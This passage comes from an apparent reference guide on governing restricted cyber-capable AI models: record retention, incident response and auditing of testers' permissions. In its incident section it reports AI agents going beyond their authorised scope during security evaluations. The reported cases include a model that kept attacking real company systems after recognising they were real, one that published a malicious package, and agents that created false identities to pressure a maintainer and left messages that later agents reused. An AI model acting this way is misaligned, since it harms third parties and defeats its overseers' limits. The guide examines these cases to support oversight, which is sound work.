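If the records expire after 30 days and an investigation starts on day 28, somebody has to copy the relevant ones at once. Litigation can also force a company to keep data it would normally delete. In the copyright suit brought by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect ZDR customers, because it had never held their data. If a deployer keeps its own records, though, a court could presumably order it to produce them.

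Finally, the deployer has to review its own employees. Large companies already do this to catch insiders who steal data, but an ordinary insider-risk analyst may not understand an exploit well enough to judge it, and the testers who do understand it are the people under review. It would be sensible for somebody with testing experience but outside the team to read the alerts and report to a manager other than the team's own, though neither vendor's announcement requires this. A small firm may have to pay an outsider to do the review.

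### Does the suspect end up reviewing itself?

One objection to letting customers keep the usage records is that alerts about a company's misuse go to the company itself. A head of security who is breaking into a competitor's network could receive the alert and mark the intrusion as an authorised test. Under the 30-day rule, an Anthropic reviewer could have read the conversation and seen the competitor's name.

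Those who think the customer should keep the records can reply that the company is usually the victim. When a thief uses its key or an agent attacks its database, the company wants to know, and it can tell what is normal better than the vendor can. The same is true when an employee is dishonest, provided the alert goes to someone else. This argument covers most of the cases the vendors describe, but not those in which the company's managers are involved.

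In those cases, Anthropic still learns that there was an alert, and OpenAI learns its category and severity. Real-time classifiers continue to block requests, and either vendor can cut the customer off. A company that keeps explaining away serious alerts would probably attract attention. But the vendor can't check the explanations without seeing the content, and a real red team might produce the same series of alerts as a group of criminals.

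This also creates a risk for honest deployers. OpenAI may act against a customer based on a category and a severity, and the customer can then appeal by choosing to share relevant information. A testing team suspended halfway through a job may have to either hand over the material it wanted ZDR to protect or wait. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had said little about how it would handle false positives.

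Leaving the records with customers could weaken detection in another way. An attacker who has stolen keys from five companies can divide the work among them, so each company's store holds only a fifth of it. A vendor with all the records could connect the parts. If customers hold the records, the vendor may have only the alerts to compare, and there may not be any if each part looks harmless. The customer also controls the storage account and the keys, so it could presumably delete records or lock the scanner out. The vendor might notice the gap but couldn't recover the contents.

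Leaving the records with the vendor also creates a conflict of interest. If an agent exceeds its instructions because of a fault in the model, the vendor is partly responsible, and under the 30-day rule its employees decide which conversations to examine. The deployer needs its own copy of the records to dispute the vendor's account.

Letting a customer keep the records seems reasonable if it has an established security programme and a reviewer outside the testing team. The case is weaker for a small firm whose founder runs the tests and reads the alerts. For the most dangerous access, a vendor has a fair argument for insisting on records it can read, or at least on an outside reviewer whom the customer can't dismiss.

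### Why the deployer still needs its own log

EFS may not give a deployer a usable audit log, even though it keeps 30 days of prompts and outputs in the deployer's own account. Anthropic designed the store so that software can detect misuse, and if the deployer's staff can't read it, an auditor probably can't either. EFS also doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch jobs or managed sessions, and the store wouldn't normally contain the target owner's permission.

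Thirty days is also too short for an audit of how controls worked over time, which often covers six months or a year. If a test ended on 1 June and the auditor arrives in December, the safety store will have deleted its records of the test about five months earlier. Anthropic might keep flagged conversations for longer under the 30-day rule, but an auditor also needs a fair sample of the ordinary ones.

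The vendor's administrative records supply only part of the missing information. Anthropic's Compliance API lets customers export account activity. For the Claude Platform, it lists events such as new API keys and changes to workspaces, which help to show who had access, but it doesn't provide prompts or responses. The deployer has to record those itself when it sends the requests. On Bedrock, Anthropic suggests that customers keep prompts and completions in private storage for their own evaluation.

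A team that uses several vendors has a further reason to keep its own log. If an agent uses Claude to find a flaw and an OpenAI model to write the exploit, each vendor's monitoring covers only part of the work. Van der Hout told Observer that companies need to govern agents on different clouds and platforms as one environment, and that she doesn't think the industry has fully solved this.

The deployer's log can't replace the safety store either. Anthropic requires its own software to scan the records, and a deployer can't meet that requirement by reviewing its own log. Many deployers will therefore hold two sets of records. They should keep their own log for the audit period plus the time the auditor needs afterwards. A log containing a year's worth of working exploits and unpatched flaws would be valuable to a thief, so it needs at least as much protection as the test results.

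## What should happen when a user or the model goes beyond the permission?

Use of a restricted model goes beyond the permission when an outsider gets hold of the model, an approved tester leaves the agreed scope, or the model takes actions that nobody authorised. The deployer often can't tell at first which of these has happened. A strange login to a supplier's server could come from a thief with a stolen key, a careless tester or an agent that followed a link. The deployer should stop the activity and save the evidence before working out who was responsible.

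The best-documented cases of 2026 come from model tests run by AI companies and a government institute, not from customers. They are still a useful guide because most involved the same kind of work that approved security testers do, with some safeguards switched off.

### An unapproved person gains access

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), that person also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune's (2026) summary of the report says that one member of the group was an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used information hackers had leaked earlier to guess where the model was running. The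 group apparently didn't use the model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. It told CBS News that it had detected no breach beyond those systems. It doesn't seem to have published the outcome of the investigation, so the report is credible but unconfirmed.

If Bloomberg was right, the group kept its access for at least two weeks. The contractor's role matters to deployers too, because someone with a legitimate login for one job may let in people who have no login. Cancelling that login may not be enough if the others have found their own way in, so the deployer should also look for other accounts that connected from the same addresses.

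### An approved person exceeds the scope

The 2026 cases include no clear public example of an approved tester exceeding the scope, perhaps because companies handle such incidents privately. Suppose a tester with permission to examine a client's web server finds a password there and uses it to log in to a supplier's system, a login that only the supplier could have permitted.

The deployer should suspend the tester's access immediately, even if the login looks like a mistake. Someone outside the testing team should then compare the commands with the authorisation record as it stood at the time. If the tester misread an address, training or a clearer list may be enough. A tester who hid the login, or who was doing private work, shouldn't get access back.

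An owner who learns of a test that went beyond its permission may say that it would have agreed anyway. The deployer can keep that reply on file, but should record its real date, because a backdated permission would make the rest of the record untrustworthy.

### The model acts outside the permission

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, a model had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April.

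In the tests, the model had to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Formally, the permission covered only a simulation. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the data. But the environment, which the testing company Irregular provided, was connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

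The transcripts later allowed Anthropic to establish what each model did and, in part, why:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 entered the systems of a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning eventually recognised the systems as real, but it carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, its reasoning noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded, wrongly, that it was in a simulation.
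- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic says these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training that makes a model act as its developer intends. That seems a fair account of how each run began, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued the attack after recognising that the systems were real. Anthropic also accepts that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its surroundings. The company thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if the prompt had stated clearly which systems were in scope.

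*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case on 10 September. By then Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four evaluations, all built by the same partner, in which its models reached the open internet (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). A deployer that finds one incident should probably expect its first search to miss others.

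#### The Meta and Google cases

Irregular also tested models for other companies, including Meta. According to CTV News, Meta told reporters in early August that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed person who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the affected company's internal systems. The part of Meta's statement that CTV News quotes doesn't mention any changes. Only the affected company's logs or a full transcript from Meta could show whether the model made them.

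Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May during testing by a cybersecurity firm. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model guessed a password. In the other two, it used credentials it had found in public online repositories. Google confirmed this on 18 September after a report in the Wall Street Journal, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

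Irregular had told the affected AI companies about the fault in late July. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the incident, because the model had stopped itself each time and its safety checks had worked as intended. Stopping presumably limited the damage, but the model had already used other companies' passwords. Those companies needed to know so that they could change the passwords, and Google says it made sure that all three were told. Informing the public is a separate decision. An early announcement might have prompted Irregular's other customers to check their own tests, though Irregular's warning may have done that already.

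#### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

In the UK case, the environment worked as designed. AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with internet access for downloading tools and the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs in total. In 10 of these, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

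In the most serious sequence, the agent that proposed the malicious change on GitHub created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

AISI had granted the internet access for one purpose, but its written permission didn't tell the agents not to use it against real people. AISI had assumed that models with safety training didn't need the instruction. Mistakes in some prompts also made the exercise appear impossible to solve as intended, although agents broke the limits in some correctly configured runs too.

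AISI could reconstruct the actions from its records and attribute each one to a model, but it couldn't be certain when an agent had understood that it was dealing with real people. A transcript contains what the model wrote, which is useful but possibly incomplete evidence of its reasoning. A deployer should therefore be more confident in describing what an agent did than in describing what it "knew".

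AISI caught the activity within about three days of its start because its security team noticed unusual network traffic. Anthropic found its earliest incidents by rereading transcripts about three months after they happened. Neither organisation had monitoring designed to stop the agent during the run, and both have since promised to add or extend such monitoring.

### The first steps

No vendor's published terms set out a full response plan for these incidents. The sequence in the table draws on both the 2026 cases and ordinary practice for security incidents.

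| Step | An outsider has access | A tester exceeded the scope | The model exceeded the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Disable the account or key and end its open sessions | End the session and suspend the tester's access | Halt the agent, anything it started elsewhere, and other runs with the same set-up |
| Revoke credentials | Replace the stolen credential and any keys made with it | Cancel the tester's logins to the model and to the target | Cancel the agent's logins and close any accounts it opened |
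| Preserve logs | Login records and all prompts since the first doubtful login | The conversation, the commands and the authorisation record then in force | The transcript, network logs, prompt and settings, and an image of the machine |
| Identify owners | Everyone whose systems the intruder used the model against | The owner of each system outside the agreed list | The owner of each outside system the agent tried to enter, even if it failed |
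| Notify | The vendor and any affected owners | The target owner, any other affected owner and the vendor | The affected owners, the target owner and the vendor |
| Resume | After finding out how the credential leaked | After an independent review of the tester's conduct | After fixing the cause and testing the fix |

Stopping only the agent that triggered the alert may not end the problem. In the AISI case, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Within an hour of the alert, AISI stopped all related evaluations and isolated the machines. It later disabled internal access to the most capable models.

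The deployer should disconnect the test machine from the network but not wipe it or switch it off until someone has copied the evidence. The deployer should also copy any vendor or cloud records that are about to expire.

Testers shouldn't go back into the affected system without the owner's consent, even to see what the agent changed or to delete the files it left. Returning after learning that the system is off-limits is much harder to defend than entering by accident, and it could overwrite evidence that the owner needs. AISI worked with GitHub to remove the traces its agents had left there.

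Finding the owner can take longer than the other steps. The authorisation record gives an emergency contact for the agreed target, but it won't include organisations outside the scope. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and wrote to the organisations on 27 July. Three days later, it still hadn't managed to reach one of them.

### The Medicare case

OpenAI took much longer to notify the Australian government about an incident in June. An experimental OpenAI model without the usual public safeguards was doing a research exercise, not a security test. It was asked to look up government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, and was permitted to use only published statistics. But its environment let it reach a live website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where it found a way to run commands and retrieved data that wasn't public. OpenAI's *How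 we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed government sites in unauthorised ways.

Documents that the government later tabled in parliament give the sequence, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the Medicare statistics service |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after a review of past runs |
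| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the service offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears of the incident |

The notice came 83 days after the access and at least 29 days after OpenAI documented it. During that time, anyone else who found the same weakness could apparently have exploited it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

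Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had since learned it is "better to inform even with partial information". Accuracy is a reasonable concern, since a false alarm can make an agency shut down a public service for nothing, but the month of waiting didn't produce an accurate notice. OpenAI's public statement on 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), although the September email had reported no evidence that the model had accessed any. By then, officials had repeated the email's assurance in a briefing for their minister.

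In its first notice, the deployer should separate what it has confirmed from what it is still checking, and say when it will send the next update. It should give the times with their time zone, the addresses the traffic came from, and the accounts and files involved, so that the system's owner can search its own logs. It should also list what the model changed or copied. Services Australia spent days checking whether the model had done anything beyond what the email described.

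How a deployer sends the notice also matters. Nobody at Services Australia was expecting the message, and it arrived among tips from the public. It would have been quicker to phone the agency's security staff, then send a written notice and ask for confirmation that somebody had read it. If the deployer can't find the right person, the national cyber security agency may be able to help. In this case, the Australian Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI the day after it learned of the incident.

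OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. In the autumn, it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that this review goes back to November 2025 and that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately.

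### Telling the vendor and telling the owner

A deployer may owe notices to several parties under different rules. The table compares OpenAI's contract with the duties in UK data protection law.

| Recipient | Who has to tell them | When | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The deployer | It knows or reasonably suspects that someone has misused its credentials | Immediately |
| The UK data regulator | The organisation responsible for the personal data | After a breach of that data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, where feasible |
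| The people whose data it is | The organisation responsible for the personal data | When the risk to them is high | Without undue delay |
| The organisation responsible for the data | A company that handles the data on its behalf | After any breach of that data | Without undue delay |

Anthropic's customers have to check their own copy of the programme terms for any duty to give notice. Other countries have their own breach laws, and banks, hospitals and other regulated organisations may have to report to a sector regulator as well. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

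A deployer that has told the vendor still has a duty to tell the owner of the affected systems. The vendor needs to know so that it can block a stolen key or correct a fault in the model. The owner needs to close the hole, change its passwords and check what the intruder took, which the vendor can't do for it. The vendor may not know who the owner is, especially if it doesn't store the customer's prompts, so the deployer shouldn't count on it to pass on a warning.

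The owner may also have legal deadlines. If an agent opened a customer database, the owner usually has to report the breach, but it may not know that one happened. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July hadn't detected the break-ins. If the deployer promptly notifies the owner as well as the vendor, the owner has a chance to meet its duties.

The legal position is less clear when the affected owner is an outsider who has no contract with the deployer. Breach-reporting laws are mostly written for organisations that hold data, so the deployer might find no rule that expressly requires it to contact the owner. It should still do so, because if its agent copied personal data, the deployer may have become responsible for that data, and silence could make a later claim for damages worse. Its lawyers will probably want to check the wording of any notice, since it may serve as an admission,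 but they should do so within hours.

### Deciding whether to resume

The people who want to finish the test shouldn't decide alone whether it can continue. A manager outside the testing team could decide, with the target owner's agreement. If the vendor has suspended access, it has to agree too. The owner may reasonably refuse to resume even if the model, rather than a tester, went beyond the stated limits, because the owner only agreed to a test within them.

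Before the test resumes, the deployer should be able to explain the cause. If a model reached the internet through a misconfigured network, somebody should correct the network rules, because rewriting the prompt isn't enough. They should then use the same machine and settings to try to reach an outside address that the deployer owns. If the connection succeeds, the test stays on hold. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path before its evaluations began could have helped prevent its incidents.

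AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access in its cyber tests and checks that the intended solution works. Both measures would also suit a deployer that is restarting work. After fixing the cause, the deployer should issue a new version of the authorisation record if any limit has changed, give the testers new credentials, and have a person watch the first runs live.

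## How does an auditor check the records and controls?

An auditor of restricted model use must check whether the deployer's claims are true, for example that the owner permitted every test and that the testers stayed within that permission. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a procedure for checking this at a customer. However, an auditor can use most of the method that financial auditors use to test a company's controls. The American version is *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It covers controls over financial reporting, so it applies here only by analogy. The tests below are this reference's synthesis, not a published requirement.

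### Criteria, design and operation

The auditor first settles the criteria, the written requirements for judging the work. For the invented bank's engagement ENG-014, these would be the programme terms the bank accepted, the rules of Anthropic's Red Team tier, version 1.1 of the authorisation record, and the action table that Daniel Reid signed. Each criterion needs a date, because the rules change. On 1 December 2026, a customer in Anthropic's Defense tier may use an API key that expires within seven days, but on 1 January 2027 the customer may not. An auditor who applied the January rules to work done in the autumn would wrongly report breaches.

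The auditor then tests the design of each control by asking whether it would work if everyone followed it. Auditors usually do this with a walkthrough, following one case from beginning to end with the same documents and software the staff use. At the bank, the auditor might follow one risky exploit from the tester's request, through Reid's approval, to the agent's command. If the approval software lets any tester mark a request as approved, the design is faulty. A year's worth of recorded approvals would then prove little, since the testers could have entered them all.

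A well-designed control can still fail in use, so the auditor then tests operating effectiveness: whether the control worked as designed throughout the period, and whether the person operating it had the authority and competence to do so. Competence matters in security testing because a manager who can't tell a harmless exploit from one that might crash a server can't properly judge the requests they approve.

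The PCAOB ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough by itself. For instance, to test whether the bank removes former users, the auditor could compare the register with the vendor's user list again instead of reading a note that someone had done it.

Evidence from a longer period is also stronger. The ten days of ENG-014 include at most one of the bank's monthly comparisons, so the auditor would look at the whole year around it. If the bank moved its approvals from email to a ticket system in July, the auditor would need to test both methods to draw a conclusion about the year.

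The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite some deviations. In security testing, a monthly review signed two days late is a deviation of this kind. But the auditor should treat an exploit run against a stranger's server as an incident and report it separately from any conclusion about the control, even if the control worked well for the rest of the year.

### Claims and evidence

The table sets out one way to test the main claims a deployer might make.

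| Area | Claim | Evidence | Test | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor approval | The vendor approved this organisation for this tier and kind of work | Application and terms, approval notice, workspace settings | Match the account, tier and dates with the sessions | The approval belongs to another company account, or covers only internal work |
| User access | Only approved people could use reduced safeguards | Register of users, vendor's user list, personnel records | Compare all three on several dates; search for use after a departure | Access outlasts a change of job; two people share a login |
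| Target permission | Someone with authority agreed before the test | Every version of the authorisation record, proof of the signer's powers | Contact the signer independently; compare the signing date with the first session | The signature is late, or the signer didn't control the system |
| Limits of use | Sessions stayed within the agreed purpose, systems and actions | Usage log, network and server logs, approvals | Compare every destination with the asset list; try a forbidden connection safely | The agent reached an unlisted server, or approval came after the command |
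| Logging | The log is complete and nobody has altered it | Usage log, vendor's usage totals, target's logs, list of people with editing rights | Match entries between the logs in both directions | Days are missing, an agent ran unlogged, or testers can edit entries |
| Incident response | The deployer stops, investigates and reports incidents | Alerts, incident files, notices to owners | Run a timed drill; follow an old alert to its conclusion | Staff close alerts unread, or the emergency contact doesn't answer |

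Several of these controls depend on a manager reviewing and signing something. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body for the auditing profession, warns in a guide that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review worked. The auditor has to examine how the manager found and investigated differences, and what information they used.

Suppose the invented bank's head of security signs the November user comparison and writes "no differences". That month, Owen Price kept his access for seven hours and twenty minutes after he moved to the fraud team. The reviewer probably checked only the people on the vendor's list on 30 November, when Price was no longer on it. The signature is genuine and the statement was true that day, but the review couldn't have detected a late removal earlier in the month. The auditor would recommend that the bank compare dates as well as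 names.

The auditor also needs to know where each document came from. Anthropic asks applicants for links it can check independently, and says a screenshot usually isn't enough. An auditor should be at least as strict. A tester can crop a screenshot of the user list or take it on a day when the list happens to be in order, so the auditor should export the list personally or watch an administrator do it.

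### Tracing in both directions

An auditor can start with an action in the log and look for the permission that covers it, or start with a permission and look for everything the testers did under it. These methods reveal different faults, so a thorough audit includes both.

Suppose the invented bank's usage log has an entry for Thursday 12 November in which an agent runs an exploit against PAY-STG-01 at 14:32. That server is on the asset list, the time is within the permitted hours, and the authorisation record allows exploit validation. Version 1.1 of the record was in force, Reid had signed it a week earlier, and the bank's system register lists him as the application's owner. Anthropic's approval for internal Red Team work dates from 28 October. The entry passes these checks, but the action table requires Reid's written approval for an exploit that might crash a server, so somebody competent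 still has to read the code to decide whether the agent needed that approval.

The trace stops at the account because the register for the first day of testing lists five people and no agent. Under the bank's limits, the agent should have its own entry, with a named employee responsible for it. The bank may keep agent accounts in another list, or the agent may have used a tester's login. Until the bank explains this, the auditor can't say who was responsible for the exploit, even though the exploit seems to have been within scope.

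Each link in this trace must have been valid at 14:32 on 12 November, regardless of what the records show at the time of the audit. Time zone differences can cause false results. Many systems log in Coordinated Universal Time, which matches London time in November but is an hour behind it in July. A July session logged at 17:30 would have started at 18:30 in London, after the end of a working day that finishes at 18:00.

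To trace in the other direction, the auditor takes the signed ENG-014 record and lists the sessions, commands, approvals, findings and perhaps exploit files that the work should have produced. If the usage log contains nothing for Tuesday 17 November, the team may have been writing its report, but if the staging server's log contains traffic from the test machine that day, the usage log is incomplete. Each finding in the report should also lead back to a session. An exploit in the project folder with no matching session may have come from a person, another vendor's model or somebody's private account.

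An auditor who starts from logged actions can't find an action that nobody logged, and one who starts from permissions can't find a test for which nobody created a permission. Either missing record could hide the most serious misuse.

### Records the testers don't control

An auditor should compare the deployer's log with records from systems that the testers can't edit. The vendor holds some of these records. Its account events record when administrators created keys or changed a workspace, and its bill should include usage totals. If billed usage is twice the logged usage, the auditor should ask about unlogged agents, uploaded files and batch jobs before suspecting dishonesty. The totals won't match exactly, because software may retry a failed request or count a session differently.

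The vendor may have deleted its copy of the prompts by the time of the audit, so the auditor also needs network logs, login records and the target's own logs. If the bank keeps its log as a hash chain, in which each entry includes a code computed from the previous entry, the auditor can recompute the codes to detect later edits. This won't detect actions that were never logged.

#### Testing a network block without causing harm

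A firewall may not be enforcing its settings on the route that an agent takes. The auditor can test this without accessing anyone else's systems. The bank sets up a web page at an outside address that it owns and leaves the address off the permitted list. With written approval, a technician then tries to open the page from the test machine, using the agent's account and settings.

The connection should fail, the firewall should log the attempt, and an alert should reach whoever is supposed to receive it. The technician should also open a permitted address from the same machine. If that fails too, the machine may be offline, and the first failure doesn't show that the block works. The technician should repeat the test with both the page's name and its numerical address, since some filters block only one of them. The technician should also try from PAY-STG-01, because an agent that took control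 of that server could use its connections.

To test the block, the bank can put a dummy address under the same firewall rule as the card processor's real gateway. Nobody should try to reach the real gateway, because if the block failed, the audit would contact a system that the bank has no right to test.

A successful block shows that the rule worked on the day of the test. To check the rest of the period, the auditor needs the firewall's change history. If someone opened the network for two hours on 13 November to install a tool, a test in January won't reveal it.

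#### Interviews

Interviews are weak evidence that a control worked, but they often reveal what to look for. The auditor should speak to the testers separately and ask about particular events. "What did you do the last time the agent found a password?" is more useful than "Do you follow the action table?", because almost everyone will answer yes to the second question. The auditor could ask Reid to describe a request he refused. If he can't remember refusing one, the auditor might check how quickly he usually approves requests.

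The payments duty manager has authority to stop the test, so the auditor should ask them to show how. A manager who has to look up the procedure, or whose login has expired, would probably not stop an agent in time. When an answer conflicts with the log, the auditor should look for a third record before deciding which is wrong.

### How many sessions should the auditor read?

Auditors often read a random sample because they can't read everything. A clean sample gives some assurance, and the amount is easy to calculate. Suppose a proportion *p* of all sessions broke the limits. The chance that one random session is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random sessions are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance equal to 5% gives the upper bound on *p*:

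*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an auditor checks a sample of 25 sessions and finds no faults, they can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 11% of all sessions were faulty. If the fault rate were higher than that, a sample of 25 would be clean less than one time in twenty. With 59 clean sessions, the upper limit falls to about 5%. Three divided by the sample size approximates the limit.

These figures assume that the auditor draws the sessions at random from a complete list and recognises every fault. The calculation is invalid if a tester picks the 25 sessions.

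This kind of assurance is poorly suited to security testing because a single bad session can be an attack on somebody else's network. If the bank's teams ran 4,000 sessions in a year and six went outside the permitted scope, the fault rate would be 0.15%, far too low for a small sample to measure.

| Clean sessions in the sample | 95% upper bound on the fault rate | Faulty sessions that bound would allow in 4,000 | Chance that a sample this size includes any of the six |
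|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | About 450 | 4% |
| 59 | 5% | About 200 | 9% |
| 299 | 1% | About 40 | 37% |

The last column comes from a separate calculation. A sample of 25 covers 0.625% of the sessions, so each of the six has a 99.375% chance of being left out. Raising that figure to the sixth power gives a 96% chance of missing all six. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to read about 1,570 sessions, nearly 40% of the total.

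A sample can still prove that a control failed. The PCAOB points out that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control isn't working than to conclude that it is. One confirmed session against an unlisted server shows that the limit failed that day, but an auditor who finds 25 clean sessions could easily have missed others that broke the limit.

#### Checking every session by machine

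It makes more sense to have software check all 4,000 sessions and people read the exceptions. For each session, a short program can compare the account with the register, the time with the permitted hours, the engagement number with the list of valid records, and every network destination with the asset list. These checks require exact server names and dates in the authorisation record, but not another AI model.

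Suppose four of the six bad sessions in the invented year contacted unlisted servers, one ran after the permission expired, and one used a permitted server for a tester's private project. The program should flag the first five. It would pass the private project session because the label, user and server are all correct. A person might find that session by looking at those that produced an exploit but no reported finding. Human reviewers should read some of the sessions that the program passed, some chosen for features like this and others at random.

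The auditor has to test the program too. One way is to plant known faults in a copy of the log, such as an expired permission and an account missing from the register, and see whether the program catches them. The auditor should also find out who can change the program's rules. If a tester can add a server to the permitted list and remove it an hour later, the program will pass the sessions in between. The PCAOB generally treats an automated control as lower risk than one that relies on a person, but only if the general controls around the software work.

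The program can examine only the sessions it receives, so it would miss an agent that ran without logging even if it checked the whole log. The auditor therefore first compares the log with the vendor's totals and the network logs.

### What the usual certificates examine

A deployer may offer an existing certificate as proof that its controls are sound. Anthropic accepts some certificates from applicants as evidence of a real security programme, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular use of the model was authorised.

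A SOC 2 Type II report comes closest to the method described above. An independent accountant examines a service provider's controls against criteria for security and, if the provider chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. For Type II, the accountant tests how the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The provider describes the system the report covers and designs its own controls. If the description leaves out the red team's use of Claude, the accountant has no reason to examine it. The provider could add a control requiring a signed permission before every test, and the report would then contain useful evidence about that control. But the accountant would normally test only a sample of permissions, which might not include ENG-014.

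ISO/IEC 27001 certification covers an organisation's system for managing information-security risks, within a scope stated on the certificate. The auditors look at how the organisation assesses risks, chooses controls and corrects problems. The standard's reference controls include access rights and logging. Under one of them, testers and management agree on tests of operational systems in advance, which is close to the permission a security test needs. But the certificate doesn't list the tests the auditors examined, and a company with a sound procedure for agreeing tests can still start one before the system's owner has signed the authorisation.

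ISO/IEC 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI. It applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that build it, and requires them to assess the risks of their systems, consider the effects on people and set rules for responsible use. A certificate would suggest that someone at the bank had thought about how staff should use Claude, but it wouldn't show that Daniel Reid had the power to approve an attack on a payment server, or that he approved it before it began.

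CREST accredits firms that sell security testing. It assesses matters such as a firm's methods, the skills of its staff and its handling of clients' data, and the AI accreditation it launched in July adds requirements for governing AI. A client can reasonably prefer an accredited firm, but CREST can't accredit the client's own permission in advance, because that depends on who owns the system and what the owner signs.

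Certificates can still save an auditor work. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor can do less testing of other controls if the company-wide ones are good. For example, if a recent SOC 2 report lists no exceptions in its tests of leavers' accounts, the auditor might check a smaller sample of departures. The auditor should first check that the report covers the accounts the red team uses.

### Who should do the checking?

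| Who checks | What they can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer, by self-attestation | Everything, if the signer takes the trouble | Nobody tests the answer |
| Internal audit | Permissions, logs, staff and test machines | Works for the deployer and may not understand exploits |
| The vendor | Account settings, the application, and prompts if it can read them | Can't see the owner's permission or most of the deployer's network |
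| An independent firm | Whatever its contract allows | Costs more, and sees sensitive data |

Self-attestation takes little effort, and vendors rely on it for most of the security controls they require. A named person is accountable for the statement, which may encourage that person to check it. But an honest signer can be wrong about a firewall or what the testers did last week, so an attestation is better treated as a claim that still needs testing.

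Vendor review is good at finding misuse that shows in the prompts. Anthropic requires human review of automated safety flags by default in its cyber programme. But a deployer shouldn't present continued access as proof of compliance. Permitted and unpermitted tests can look identical in the prompts, so the vendor may not have noticed a violation.

For the invented bank, internal audit is probably the best choice for routine checks. The auditors can visit the test machine, read confidential code without sending it outside, and ask Reid about his authority. They should not report to the head of security, who approved the users and would be partly reviewing their own decisions. To judge the exploits, the bank could borrow a specialist from elsewhere who didn't work on the engagement.

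A testing firm with many clients has more reason to pay for independent assurance, because one report can spare each client from sending its own auditor. The report should state the period it covers, the tests the auditor performed and any exceptions found. A client will still want the records of its own security test, for the same reason that it can't rely on a SOC 2 report alone.

An independent researcher can't separate all these roles. The PCAOB recognises that small companies may need alternative controls and asks the auditor to judge whether those work. A bug bounty hunter might only need to send a trusted colleague a dated copy of the bounty rules before starting, then have the colleague compare them with the log afterwards. This is much weaker than a formal audit, but it makes it harder to invent a permission later.

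### Is there an audit standard or legal duty for deployers?

As of late 2026, there seems to be no dedicated standard for auditing a customer's use of a restricted cyber model, and neither vendor names one. The OWASP draft and CREST's requirements cover how to carry out tests. An auditor could borrow criteria from them, but they don't provide an audit method. An auditor who claims to have followed "the standard" should be asked which one. It will probably be a general standard plus criteria that the deployer chose.

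#### Illinois SB 315

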